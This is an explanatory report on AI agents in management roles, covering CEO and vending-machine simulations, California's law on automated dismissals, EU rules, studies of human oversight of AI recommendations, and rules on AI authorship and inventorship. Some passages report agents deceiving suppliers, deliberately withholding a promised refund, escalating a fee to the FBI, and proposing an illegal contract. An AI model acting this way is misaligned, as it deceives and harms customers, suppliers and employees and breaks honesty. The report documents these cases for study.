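A simulation can put people and models through the same events, which a real shop can't. The best-known example, now mostly of historical interest, is a game based on the American car industry, which Mudassir, Munir and colleagues at Cambridge described in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). The 344 human players were students and senior bank executives, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game. Each round represented a year, in which players decided on products, prices and strategy. They tried to increase the company's market value without being fired by a simulated board.

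GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner. It did well while conditions were stable and badly after shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic, because it had optimised for the short term and left little room for surprises. The researchers thought the bank executives were similarly overconfident. The result is evidence against one old model and, to some extent, against experienced managers.

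Newer tests last longer but involve simpler businesses. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied a lot between runs. In one run, it wrongly treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

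Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, which ran for a full simulated year and included dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Results were improving quickly, but the best was still only about an eighth of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

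Tests of AI in the boardroom have been narrower. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, built a prototype for boards of directors and applied it to data on gender diversity and to synthetic data based on Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, to detect manipulation of subsidiaries' values. These checks are useful to directors, but neither involves a board arguing about what the company should do.

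### What the tests leave out

People chose the aim in all of these businesses. Andon Labs decided to open a shop and told Luna to make a profit, leaving it to make decisions such as whether to stock fewer candles. The designers of the simulations scored the agents on market value or bank balance. A chief executive often has to decide what counts as success, for example whether to accept three years of losses to enter a new market, or whether to close a profitable plant.

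The time spans were also short. Andon Market has been open for less than a year, and the harder vending test lasts one simulated year. A large acquisition can take five years to succeed or fail, and the chief executive who made it may have left by then. No agent had to choose and prepare its successor, since Andon Labs installs a new model itself.

The agents negotiated mostly with suppliers over prices and with customers who wanted discounts, which is weak evidence of how they would negotiate with a union, a regulator or a hostile bidder. The agents also had few subordinates. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company run by AI agents and let one of them supervise a human intern, which he told Scientific American "went poorly". The simulated pandemic was the only crisis that resembled one a large company might face.

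Shop experiments may also understate how well AI agents would do in senior roles. A shop manager has to know what is on the shelves, and Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster. A chief executive works mostly through documents, meetings and other people's reports, which may suit a language model better. An agent that can't run a gift shop might still make good decisions about a large company's budget. Nobody has shown that an AI system, unlike a human, must master the junior job before it can do the senior one.

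### If the systems improve

These failures are a good reason to keep people in charge now. Andon Labs' staff had to remind Luna of its own rules, and Anthropic's staff had to stop an illegal contract and a job offer below the minimum wage. Without these interventions, employees and customers would have suffered the consequences as well as the owners. Bad human managers make different mistakes from one another, but Anthropic says that agents built on similar models tend to fail for similar reasons, so errors could spread across many companies at once.

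It's less clear that the failures justify a legal ban. Owners already have a reason not to appoint an agent that loses their money. The law also doesn't normally require human directors to be good at business. Directors of ordinary companies don't have to pass an exam, and a founder can make an incompetent relative chief executive. A rule that excludes AI systems for incompetence therefore holds them to a standard that people don't have to meet. Supporters of a ban could reply that an incompetent human executive can ruin only one company, while thousands of companies could install the same model in a week.

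A ban based on incompetence would also lose its justification if the systems became competent. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and Petersson expects better models to make Andon Market profitable before the lease ends. Romanova predicts that companies with effective AI management will outcompete others and use the proceeds to buy even better systems. Legislators who justify a ban by incompetence should give it an expiry date or specify what evidence would end it. Ohio's bill does neither, which makes sense only if it is based on accountability or Claggett's religious view of human beings.

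More competent AI could even strengthen the case for reserving senior roles for humans. Anthropic suspected that many of Claudius's bad decisions came from its training to be helpful. The obvious remedy is to train models to pursue goals harder, and Petersson told TIME that developers increasingly do this. LobsterBlog quotes him as saying that if such models could also fire people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". There is some evidence for his worry. When Claude Opus 4.6 set its record on the vending test, it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it deliberately never paid. Anyone who objects to that conduct has a reason to keep even competent AI out of senior posts, though stricter rules on conduct might also address the problem.

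### Testing an AI chief executive

One successful company wouldn't show that an AI system can do a chief executive's job, because luck affects company results too much. A better test would take many similar companies and assign AI or human chief executives by lot. Suppose the yearly return on each company's shares has a standard deviation of 40%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points a year at the usual 5% significance level. The number of companies needed in each group for a one-year test is roughly:

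2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 251

If the test ran for five years and compared average yearly returns, chance would matter less and about 50 companies in each group would be enough. Both figures assume the companies' results are independent. If every AI-led company used the same model, one flaw could affect them all, so the test would need several models or many more companies.

The owners would have to give the agent only a broad mandate and let it choose the aims, including whether to sell or close the business. The test should also include attempts to deceive it, such as forged board resolutions, and at least one unannounced crisis. Illegal acts and mistreatment of staff should count as failures even if profitable. Someone should record every human intervention, including prompts like the one Andon Labs gave Luna before the dismissal, because otherwise the test could credit the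 agent with successes that depended on human help.

The comparison should also include human chief executives who use AI as an assistant, since companies could still employ them if the post were reserved for humans. They would probably perform better than executives working alone. If they did as well as the agents, reserving the post would cost shareholders little, but if they did much worse, supporters of the rule would have to argue that accountability or legitimacy was worth the difference.

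It would be hard for a five-year test to keep up with the technology. Andon Market has used at least three models in eight months, so researchers would end up judging a series of systems and the people who decided when to replace them. Large companies would be unlikely to volunteer. Andon Labs has released Pion, an agent that lets others hand over a business. This should produce more cases, though Pion so far has a waiting list. Owners who use it may also differ from those who don't, and may be more willing to publicise success than failure. Delaware's proposed trial could supply official records, although Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that the draft would exempt many of them from public disclosure.

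## California's ban on firing by automated system alone

Andon Labs chose to have people review Luna's recommendation to dismiss a clerk at Andon Market before acting on it. From 1 July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 (SB 947) will require a human check on such recommendations. The act reserves a decision for humans rather than a position, so an AI agent can still manage a shop, but its output alone can't be the basis for disciplining or dismissing an employee.

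Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other US state has such a ban.

### What the act requires

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers "automated decision systems". These use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The text excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, but it would almost certainly cover Luna's recommendation to dismiss the clerk.

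An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The act doesn't define either degree of reliance. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the meaning of "primarily". If a manager fires someone because of a low productivity score and two complaints from colleagues, it is hard to say whether the score was the main reason.

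The reviewer can consult personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or witnesses, but the act also allows a review based solely on the data behind the system's output. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence, when her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. The employer can't use that flag, but a reviewer who checked only the timecards, as the act allows, wouldn't find out about the leave.

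An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must tell the employee so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must also state that a human corroborated the output and give a human contact, who need not be the person who made the decision. The employee can ask for a description of her data that the system used. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for workers who answer for outcomes that an AI system effectively decided, and the contact could easily become one of them.

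The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can also award punitive damages. Employees have no right to sue under the act itself, but according to the National Law Review article on the act, some will probably try to sue under a state law that lets workers pursue Labor Code penalties.

Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act. This helps employees a great deal, because the employer holds the records. The clause appears to contain a drafting error, since it applies when a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. A court would probably read the clause to include dismissals, because the same sentence later mentions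 them.

The bigger problem is that an employee may never learn that a system was involved. Employers have to send the notice only if they relied primarily on a system, so an employer that wrongly classes its reliance as minor sends nothing, and the employee then has little reason to complain.

### Decisions outside the act

The act doesn't require human review of hiring, pay, promotion or shifts. A system could cut an employee's hours until she resigned, and the duty to corroborate wouldn't apply. Unions can also waive the act in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

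The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes how a machine fired a man named Diallo. His manager had lost his own job and hadn't renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system cancelled Diallo's access, nobody could stop it, and the firm needed three weeks to find out why. The committee says the bill addresses precisely this situation, but it might not have helped Diallo, because the system seems to have applied a simple rule about expired contracts without producing a score or recommendation.

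The act also leaves unclear how it applies to senior executives' decisions. Suppose an AI agent recommends closing a warehouse, and 300 people lose their jobs. Each dismissal looks like a termination decision, but peer reviews and personnel files can't show whether the warehouse should close. A companion law, SB 951, covers mass layoffs that result from automation. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that employers must disclose which job functions they are automating. This disclosure would tell workers that AI had replaced them, but not whether an AI system had chosen to close the site.

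### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools, and to limits on using customer ratings. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions worked before adding more.

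The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) differs from the enacted law in these ways:

| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that can't rest on a system alone | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation of accounts | Discipline and dismissal |
| Notice before use | To affected workers and job applicants | None |
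| Reviewer's task under primary reliance | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, from the system's own data if she chooses |
| If the output proves wrong | No stated consequence | Employer can't use it |
| Access to data | Copy of the latest 12 months | Description |
| Customer ratings | Can't be the only or primary input | No limit |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Shifts to the employer |

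SB 947 therefore asks less of the reviewer but gives more force to what she finds.

The April 2026 version of the bill was much stricter. It required an independent investigation whenever a system assisted with a decision, and it let workers sue. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the investigation requirement would apply whether the system contributed 1% of a decision or 99%. The criticism was fair, since an employer might have had to investigate a case twice just because software had sorted the timecards.

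Legislators restored the "primarily" threshold and kept the independent investigation until at least June, but the enacted text dropped the investigation. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) also show legislators removing the right to sue, and later the references to workers and deactivation. Removing those references leaves out most people who drive for Uber or Lyft in California, because state law treats them as contractors.

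### Two European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

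In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency claimed it hadn't made a decision.

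The judgment is based on real rather than formal authority. California requires a human check when a decision relies primarily on a score. In the EU, a score that others strongly rely on may itself count as the decision, which Article 22 then prohibits unless an exception applies.

The second rule, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who find work through an app, including the self-employed. Usually called the Platform Work Directive, it aims among other things to promote human oversight of algorithmic management. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that, without such protection, an app can end a gig worker's income overnight by deactivating her account.

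EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may impose fines. Until a late country adopts the directive, its workers generally can't enforce it against a private platform, though they can still rely on the GDPR.

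### A dismissal confirmed in 30 seconds

Suppose a delivery platform employs couriers in Los Angeles, Berlin and Milan and uses the same software in each city. The software flags a courier for missing nine shifts and recommends dismissal. Her manager reads the summary and clicks "confirm" 30 seconds later. The courier was on protected sick leave, which the company had recorded in a file the software couldn't read.

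In Los Angeles after July 2027, the state could argue that the manager added no judgement of her own, so the company relied solely on the software. The company would answer that it relied primarily on the software and that the manager corroborated the output. In thirty seconds, the manager could count nine missed shifts on a screen but not find out why the courier missed them. If she checked the attendance record, a court might well accept that as corroboration, although the dismissal could still break the laws that protect sick leave.

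The most useful evidence would be the software's log of what the manager opened and for how long. A missing notice would also prove a breach if the company had relied primarily on the flag. Because the burden of proof shifts, a company that kept no logs would have trouble defending itself.

California's privacy rules, which apply to larger businesses, are stricter. They count a human as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. A manager who read only the summary would not count. The company would then have to give the courier more information about the system, even if it had complied with SB 947.

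In Berlin, the GDPR applies, and a click doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found it hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

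The courier could also cite SCHUFA and argue that the flag was itself the decision. She would need evidence that managers nearly always follow the flags, for example that they confirmed 98 of the last 100. In SCHUFA, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judgment's application is less certain when the same company produces the score and acts on it, because the court was worried about a gap in legal protection when two companies split those roles. A breach of Article 22 can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

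In Milan, the platform would argue that a human made the decision because the manager clicked the button. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for considering a dismissal, so Article 10(5) on its own could leave the manager as a figurehead. Other provisions help. The people who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The courier is entitled to written reasons by the day the dismissal takes effect and, if she asks for a review, to a reasoned reply within two weeks.

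To prove a breach, she could show that managers had no real power to refuse, that the platform penalised them for refusing, or that her written reasons merely repeated the software's summary. The review might help her more, because she can tell the platform that she was ill, which both the software and the manager missed.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

All these rules assume that a human who reviews an AI system's recommendations will catch at least some of its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that made this assumption and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who supervises it.

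Later experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gave 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations on whom to hire or lend to. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

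In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

Training and time don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. That is an average of 12.5 minutes per case, 25 times as long as the courier's manager took. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.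 Those doctors scored 73%, while the doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 85%.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Time pressure, payments for correct answers and feedback all affected performance, but people still tended to follow the assistant when it was wrong.

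None of these experiments involved managers dismissing people they knew. A manager who has worked with an employee for years may notice that an accusation is out of character, and may examine it more carefully if she has to tell the employee herself. The experiments are therefore better evidence about large employers and platforms, where the reviewer may never have met the worker.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

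Human review only adds delay if the reviewer always agrees with the system, and it may do more harm than good if the reviewer often disagrees. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire people with lower scores over people with higher ones, and those who did this more often ended up with employees who left sooner. Their exceptions therefore seem to have reflected bias or mistakes more than useful private knowledge. Length of stay doesn't measure how well someone does the job, but the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

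*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the humans were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the average is now mostly of historical interest. But cases where the AI is better become more common as AI systems improve.

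Suppose software flags 1,000 employees for dismissal and is right about 900 of them. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of the wrong flags, or 30 employees, but clear 5% of those flagged correctly, or 45 employees.

| | Wrongly dismissed | Wrongly kept | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review | 70 | 45 | 115 |

Review increases the total number of mistakes from 100 to 115, because it prevents 30 wrongful dismissals but leads the company to wrongly keep 45 more people. It therefore does more good than harm if a wrongful dismissal is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping someone (45 ÷ 30). Most people would probably say that it is, since the company can reconsider an employee it kept, while a person it dismissed may lose her home.

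If the software were right about 990 employees, the same reviewers would save three people and wrongly clear about 50. A wrongful dismissal would then have to be more than 16 times as bad as a wrongful clearance for the review to do more good than harm. So a rule that does good now could do harm later if reviewers don't improve along with the software. Comparing accuracy alone would be a mistake in both cases, because it treats the two errors as equally serious.

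### Conditions for meaningful review

The most important condition is probably independent evidence. A reviewer who looks only at the system's data can find a miscount but can't discover that an absence was sick leave. Often the easiest way to get new information would be to ask the employee for her account before the decision takes effect. The April version of SB 947 required an independent investigation, the safeguard that would have helped most in the courier's case, but the Legislature removed it. The Legislature could have met much of the employers' objection by keeping the requirement only for decisions that rely primarily on a system.

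Reviewing 1,000 flags takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each, and 500 hours at 30 minutes each. If a manager costs $60 an hour, a 30-minute review adds about $30 to a case. If the $500 penalty were the only remedy, skipping the review would be cheaper unless the state caught more than 6% of violations. The penalty may therefore be too low to deter large employers, although the risk of punitive damages adds to the deterrent.

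Recording reasons makes it possible to check the reviewer's work, but requiring them only from managers who overrule the software could make those managers more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An employer should therefore ask for reasons whether or not the manager follows the software, and the reasons for a dismissal should cite something other than the software's score.

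The power to refuse is harder to get right. A reviewer who risks her job by disagreeing isn't really free to disagree, so the directive's protection for people who override a system is valuable. But Hoffman, Kahn and Li's results suggest that unlimited discretion can also make decisions worse. An employer could let reviewers pause any dismissal, but ask them to identify a fact the system missed or misread before closing the case. This would favour the employee while the facts were in doubt and still discourage managers from protecting their friends.

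Regulators could audit how often reviewers overrule the system, but that rate alone wouldn't show whether reviewers were catching its mistakes. In the invented example, reviewers overruled 75 of 1,000 flags, or 7.5%, and most of those decisions were wrong. Better reviewers could have produced the same rate by catching 75 of the 100 mistakes. An auditor would need to reinvestigate a random sample of both confirmed and overruled cases. Employers could also plant a few fictitious cases with known errors, as airports do to test baggage screeners. A reviewer who confirmed most of the planted errors would be failing, even if her overrule rate looked reasonable.

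Green goes further, arguing that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. California could apply the same principle by requiring employers to show that their reviewers catch a minimum share of planted errors. That rule would be easier to enforce than one that depends on whether reliance was "sole" or "primary", though small employers might need the software's supplier to run the tests.

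Such audits would work much less well for senior decisions. A platform may review thousands of dismissals a year, but a board might consider only three acquisitions, too few for an overrule rate to mean much. A rule for boards would have to rely more on independent evidence, such as a separate valuation by people who hadn't seen the AI system's recommendation.

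## Rules that only people can be authors, inventors and grant leaders

Ohio's bill is still in committee, but science already has rules that reserve some roles for people. Journals don't accept an AI system as an author, the American and British patent offices don't accept one as an inventor, and large research funders describe a grant's leader in terms that fit only a person. These rules exist for different reasons, and some are easier to break without being caught.

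### Who can be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, every author must meet four conditions:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content
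- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity

An AI system can do much of what the first two conditions describe, and it could easily give the approval the third requires. ICMJE excludes chatbots because of the fourth condition, since they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

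The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, takes the same view. It adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. This legal reason depends more on company law than on science. If Delaware created AI-managed companies, one could sign a licence but might still be unable to explain where a data point came from.

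Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, bans "assigning authorship or accountability to AI systems or tools" in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. But *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) allows researchers to use AI to compare methods or stress-test research questions. They may also use it for interpretation that introduces new intellectual content, as long as they take care and a person checks the output.

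*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for research. Researchers used the system to automate parts of a project on training neural networks, then checked and edited the manuscript. The ALIFE 2026 conference on artificial life accepted the paper for a main talk. According to *The Agentic Scientist*, the human authors remain responsible for the accepted paper's methods, claims, authorship and disclosure.

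ICMJE's conditions don't work well for research that an AI system did almost alone. Suppose the system chose the design, analysed the data and interpreted the results, and a professor read the draft closely and approved it. She meets the last three conditions but arguably not the first, since ICMJE says that general supervision isn't enough. Strictly, the paper has no author. In practice, the professor would probably sign it and describe her reading as interpretation. ICMJE lets the authors decide who qualifies and refers disputes to their institution. An AI system is unlikely to start such a dispute, though an omitted junior researcher might.

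### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system to be the first author, a position that in many fields goes to whoever did most of the work. People could be co-authors. The organisers report the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

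The conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, and human experts then read the 79 with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

Authors had to estimate how much of the work AI did at each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. The acceptance rate was therefore about 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that better work involved more human input. They may be right, but with so few accepted papers, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%).

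People were more involved in forming hypotheses and designing experiments than in analysing data and writing. Several authors complained that the models lacked creativity or overstated weak results. The organisers ran an automated search for every cited work and found at least one suspicious reference in about 56% of submissions. Some of the flagged works may exist, but the organisers concluded that human co-authors need to check references carefully.

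The AI reviewers disagreed about quality. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models review papers.

AI-generated papers also did worse than human-written ones at ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists. Reviewers accepted 31.7% of the 82 AI-generated papers and 50% of the 32 human-written ones, according to *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform that handled the submissions. *AiraXiv* presents the gap as evidence that the platform filtered for quality. The acceptance rates alone can't show this, because reviewers might have marked papers down for being AI-generated.

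Both conferences showed that AI systems can produce some work that reviewers accept, but they didn't test ICMJE's objection to AI authors. Testing that objection would require finding a serious error in a paper and seeing whether its AI first author could explain and correct it.

### Thaler's patent applications

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor and said he had not invented either product.

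The US Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court that hears patent cases held that this means a human being. The court did not decide whether people could patent inventions they had made with AI's help.

The UK Supreme Court also held, in December 2023, that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Thaler had also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer owns the calf of her cow. The court rejected this argument. It added that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. This gives applicants a strong reason to name themselves as inventors and describe their AI systems as tools.

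The courts had a narrower reason for these decisions than the journals had for their rules. They interpreted the words of two statutes, and neither decision depended on whether DABUS could be held responsible for anything. A legislature could change the result by amending the definition of "inventor".

### Who invented the molecule

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its guidance on AI in November 2025. The new guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test of inventorship whether or not someone used AI.

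Courts test inventorship by conception, which means having in mind a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention in working form. The inventor must have a specific solution to the problem, not just a "general goal or research plan." The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research.

Suppose a scientist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme without harming the liver. The system proposes a structure that no one has described before. Her laboratory makes the molecule, and it works.

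She had only a goal when she typed the request, so she hadn't conceived the molecule. Successful tests don't necessarily make her the inventor either. The USPTO quotes its definition of conception from a 1994 case about AZT, an early HIV drug. The court held that the drug company's scientists had conceived most of the disputed inventions before government scientists tested the drug, so the government scientists were not joint inventors of those inventions.

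Her best argument is that, after reading the proposal, she had a complete idea of the molecule and could describe it exactly. In its guidance, USPTO asks whether a person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and it accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and remain tools. But the guidance still requires a human to have conceived the invention, and someone who reads a finished idea in a colleague's notebook hasn't conceived it. The more natural reading is that nobody invented the molecule, though USPTO doesn't address the case directly and a court could disagree.

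Small changes to the story would help her:

| What the scientist did | Likely inventor |
|---|---|
| Asked for a molecule and tested the AI system's proposal | Nobody |
| Replaced part of the proposed structure with a specific alternative of her own | The scientist, for the changed molecule |
| Thought of using the AI system's molecule against a different disease | The scientist, for that use only |
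| Designed the molecule herself and used AI to predict its effects | The scientist |

Mondaq's *USPTO publishes new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions* advises applicants to make sure that at least one person conceived each claimed limitation (a feature that defines what the patent covers). If nobody did, the applicant cannot truthfully name an inventor. The law firm Dinsmore's *Revised Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (Implements Executive Order 14179)* notes that only human inventors can currently receive a US patent. A rival could therefore copy a molecule that no person conceived once its structure became public.

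A company might still develop an unpatentable drug proposed by an AI system, because American drug law separately keeps most generic versions of a new active ingredient off the market for about five years. But a patent lasts 20 years from filing, so the company would usually prefer one. It could ask its chemists to alter the AI system's proposal just to get a patent, even if the original was better.

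The USPTO's previous guidance, from February 2024, used the test for joint inventors, which asks whether a person made a significant contribution. The office now says that test doesn't apply when one person works with AI, because software can't be a joint inventor. The new rule is formally stricter for the scientist, who must have conceived the whole claimed invention. It may be easier to meet in practice, since examiners generally presume that the people named in an application are the true inventors.

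### Who can lead a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, defines a principal investigator in *Recipient Staff* as an "individual" with the authority and responsibility to direct the project. The definition doesn't mention AI, but a court would probably read "individual" to mean a human being, as in *Thaler v. Vidal*.

The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, describes a principal investigator as "a researcher" who takes primary responsibility for a project's science. The other conditions in the ERC (2026) work programme for 2027 are based on a human career. Applicants for a Starting Grant must have defended a PhD in the previous ten years and must spend half their working time on the project. An Advanced Grant has no such time limit but requires 30% of the investigator's working time. It's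 hard to say what a share of working time would mean for software that can run in hundreds of copies.

NIH went further after finding that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). Since 25 September 2025, it has refused applications if AI "substantially developed" them or any section of them, because it doesn't consider them the applicants' original ideas. It also accepts no more than six applications a year from each investigator. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can disallow costs, suspend or end the grant, and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

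The limit of six is easy to enforce and affects few people. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). But a laboratory that can generate 40 applications needs only seven eligible investigators to submit them all, so it has a reason to list colleagues who contributed little.

The rule on AI-developed applications is much less clear, because the notice doesn't define "substantially". One scientist might work out an experiment herself and have AI write the proposal in fluent English. Another might ask AI for 50 hypotheses, choose one and write every sentence herself. NIH's concern about original ideas applies mainly to the second scientist, but the rule's wording could also cover the first. NIH (2026) reminds researchers that they may use AI to edit or polish text where institutional, journal or funder policies allow it, but that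 helps the first scientist only if she wrote the original draft herself.

Universities have to apply the rule without a definition. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that an application contains their own original ideas and no section that AI substantially developed. The certificate covers only the proposal, so a scientist could sign it honestly, win the grant and then let an AI system direct the research.

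### Disclosure and detection

Journals mostly rely on authors to say when they have used AI, and few do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. It also found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without.

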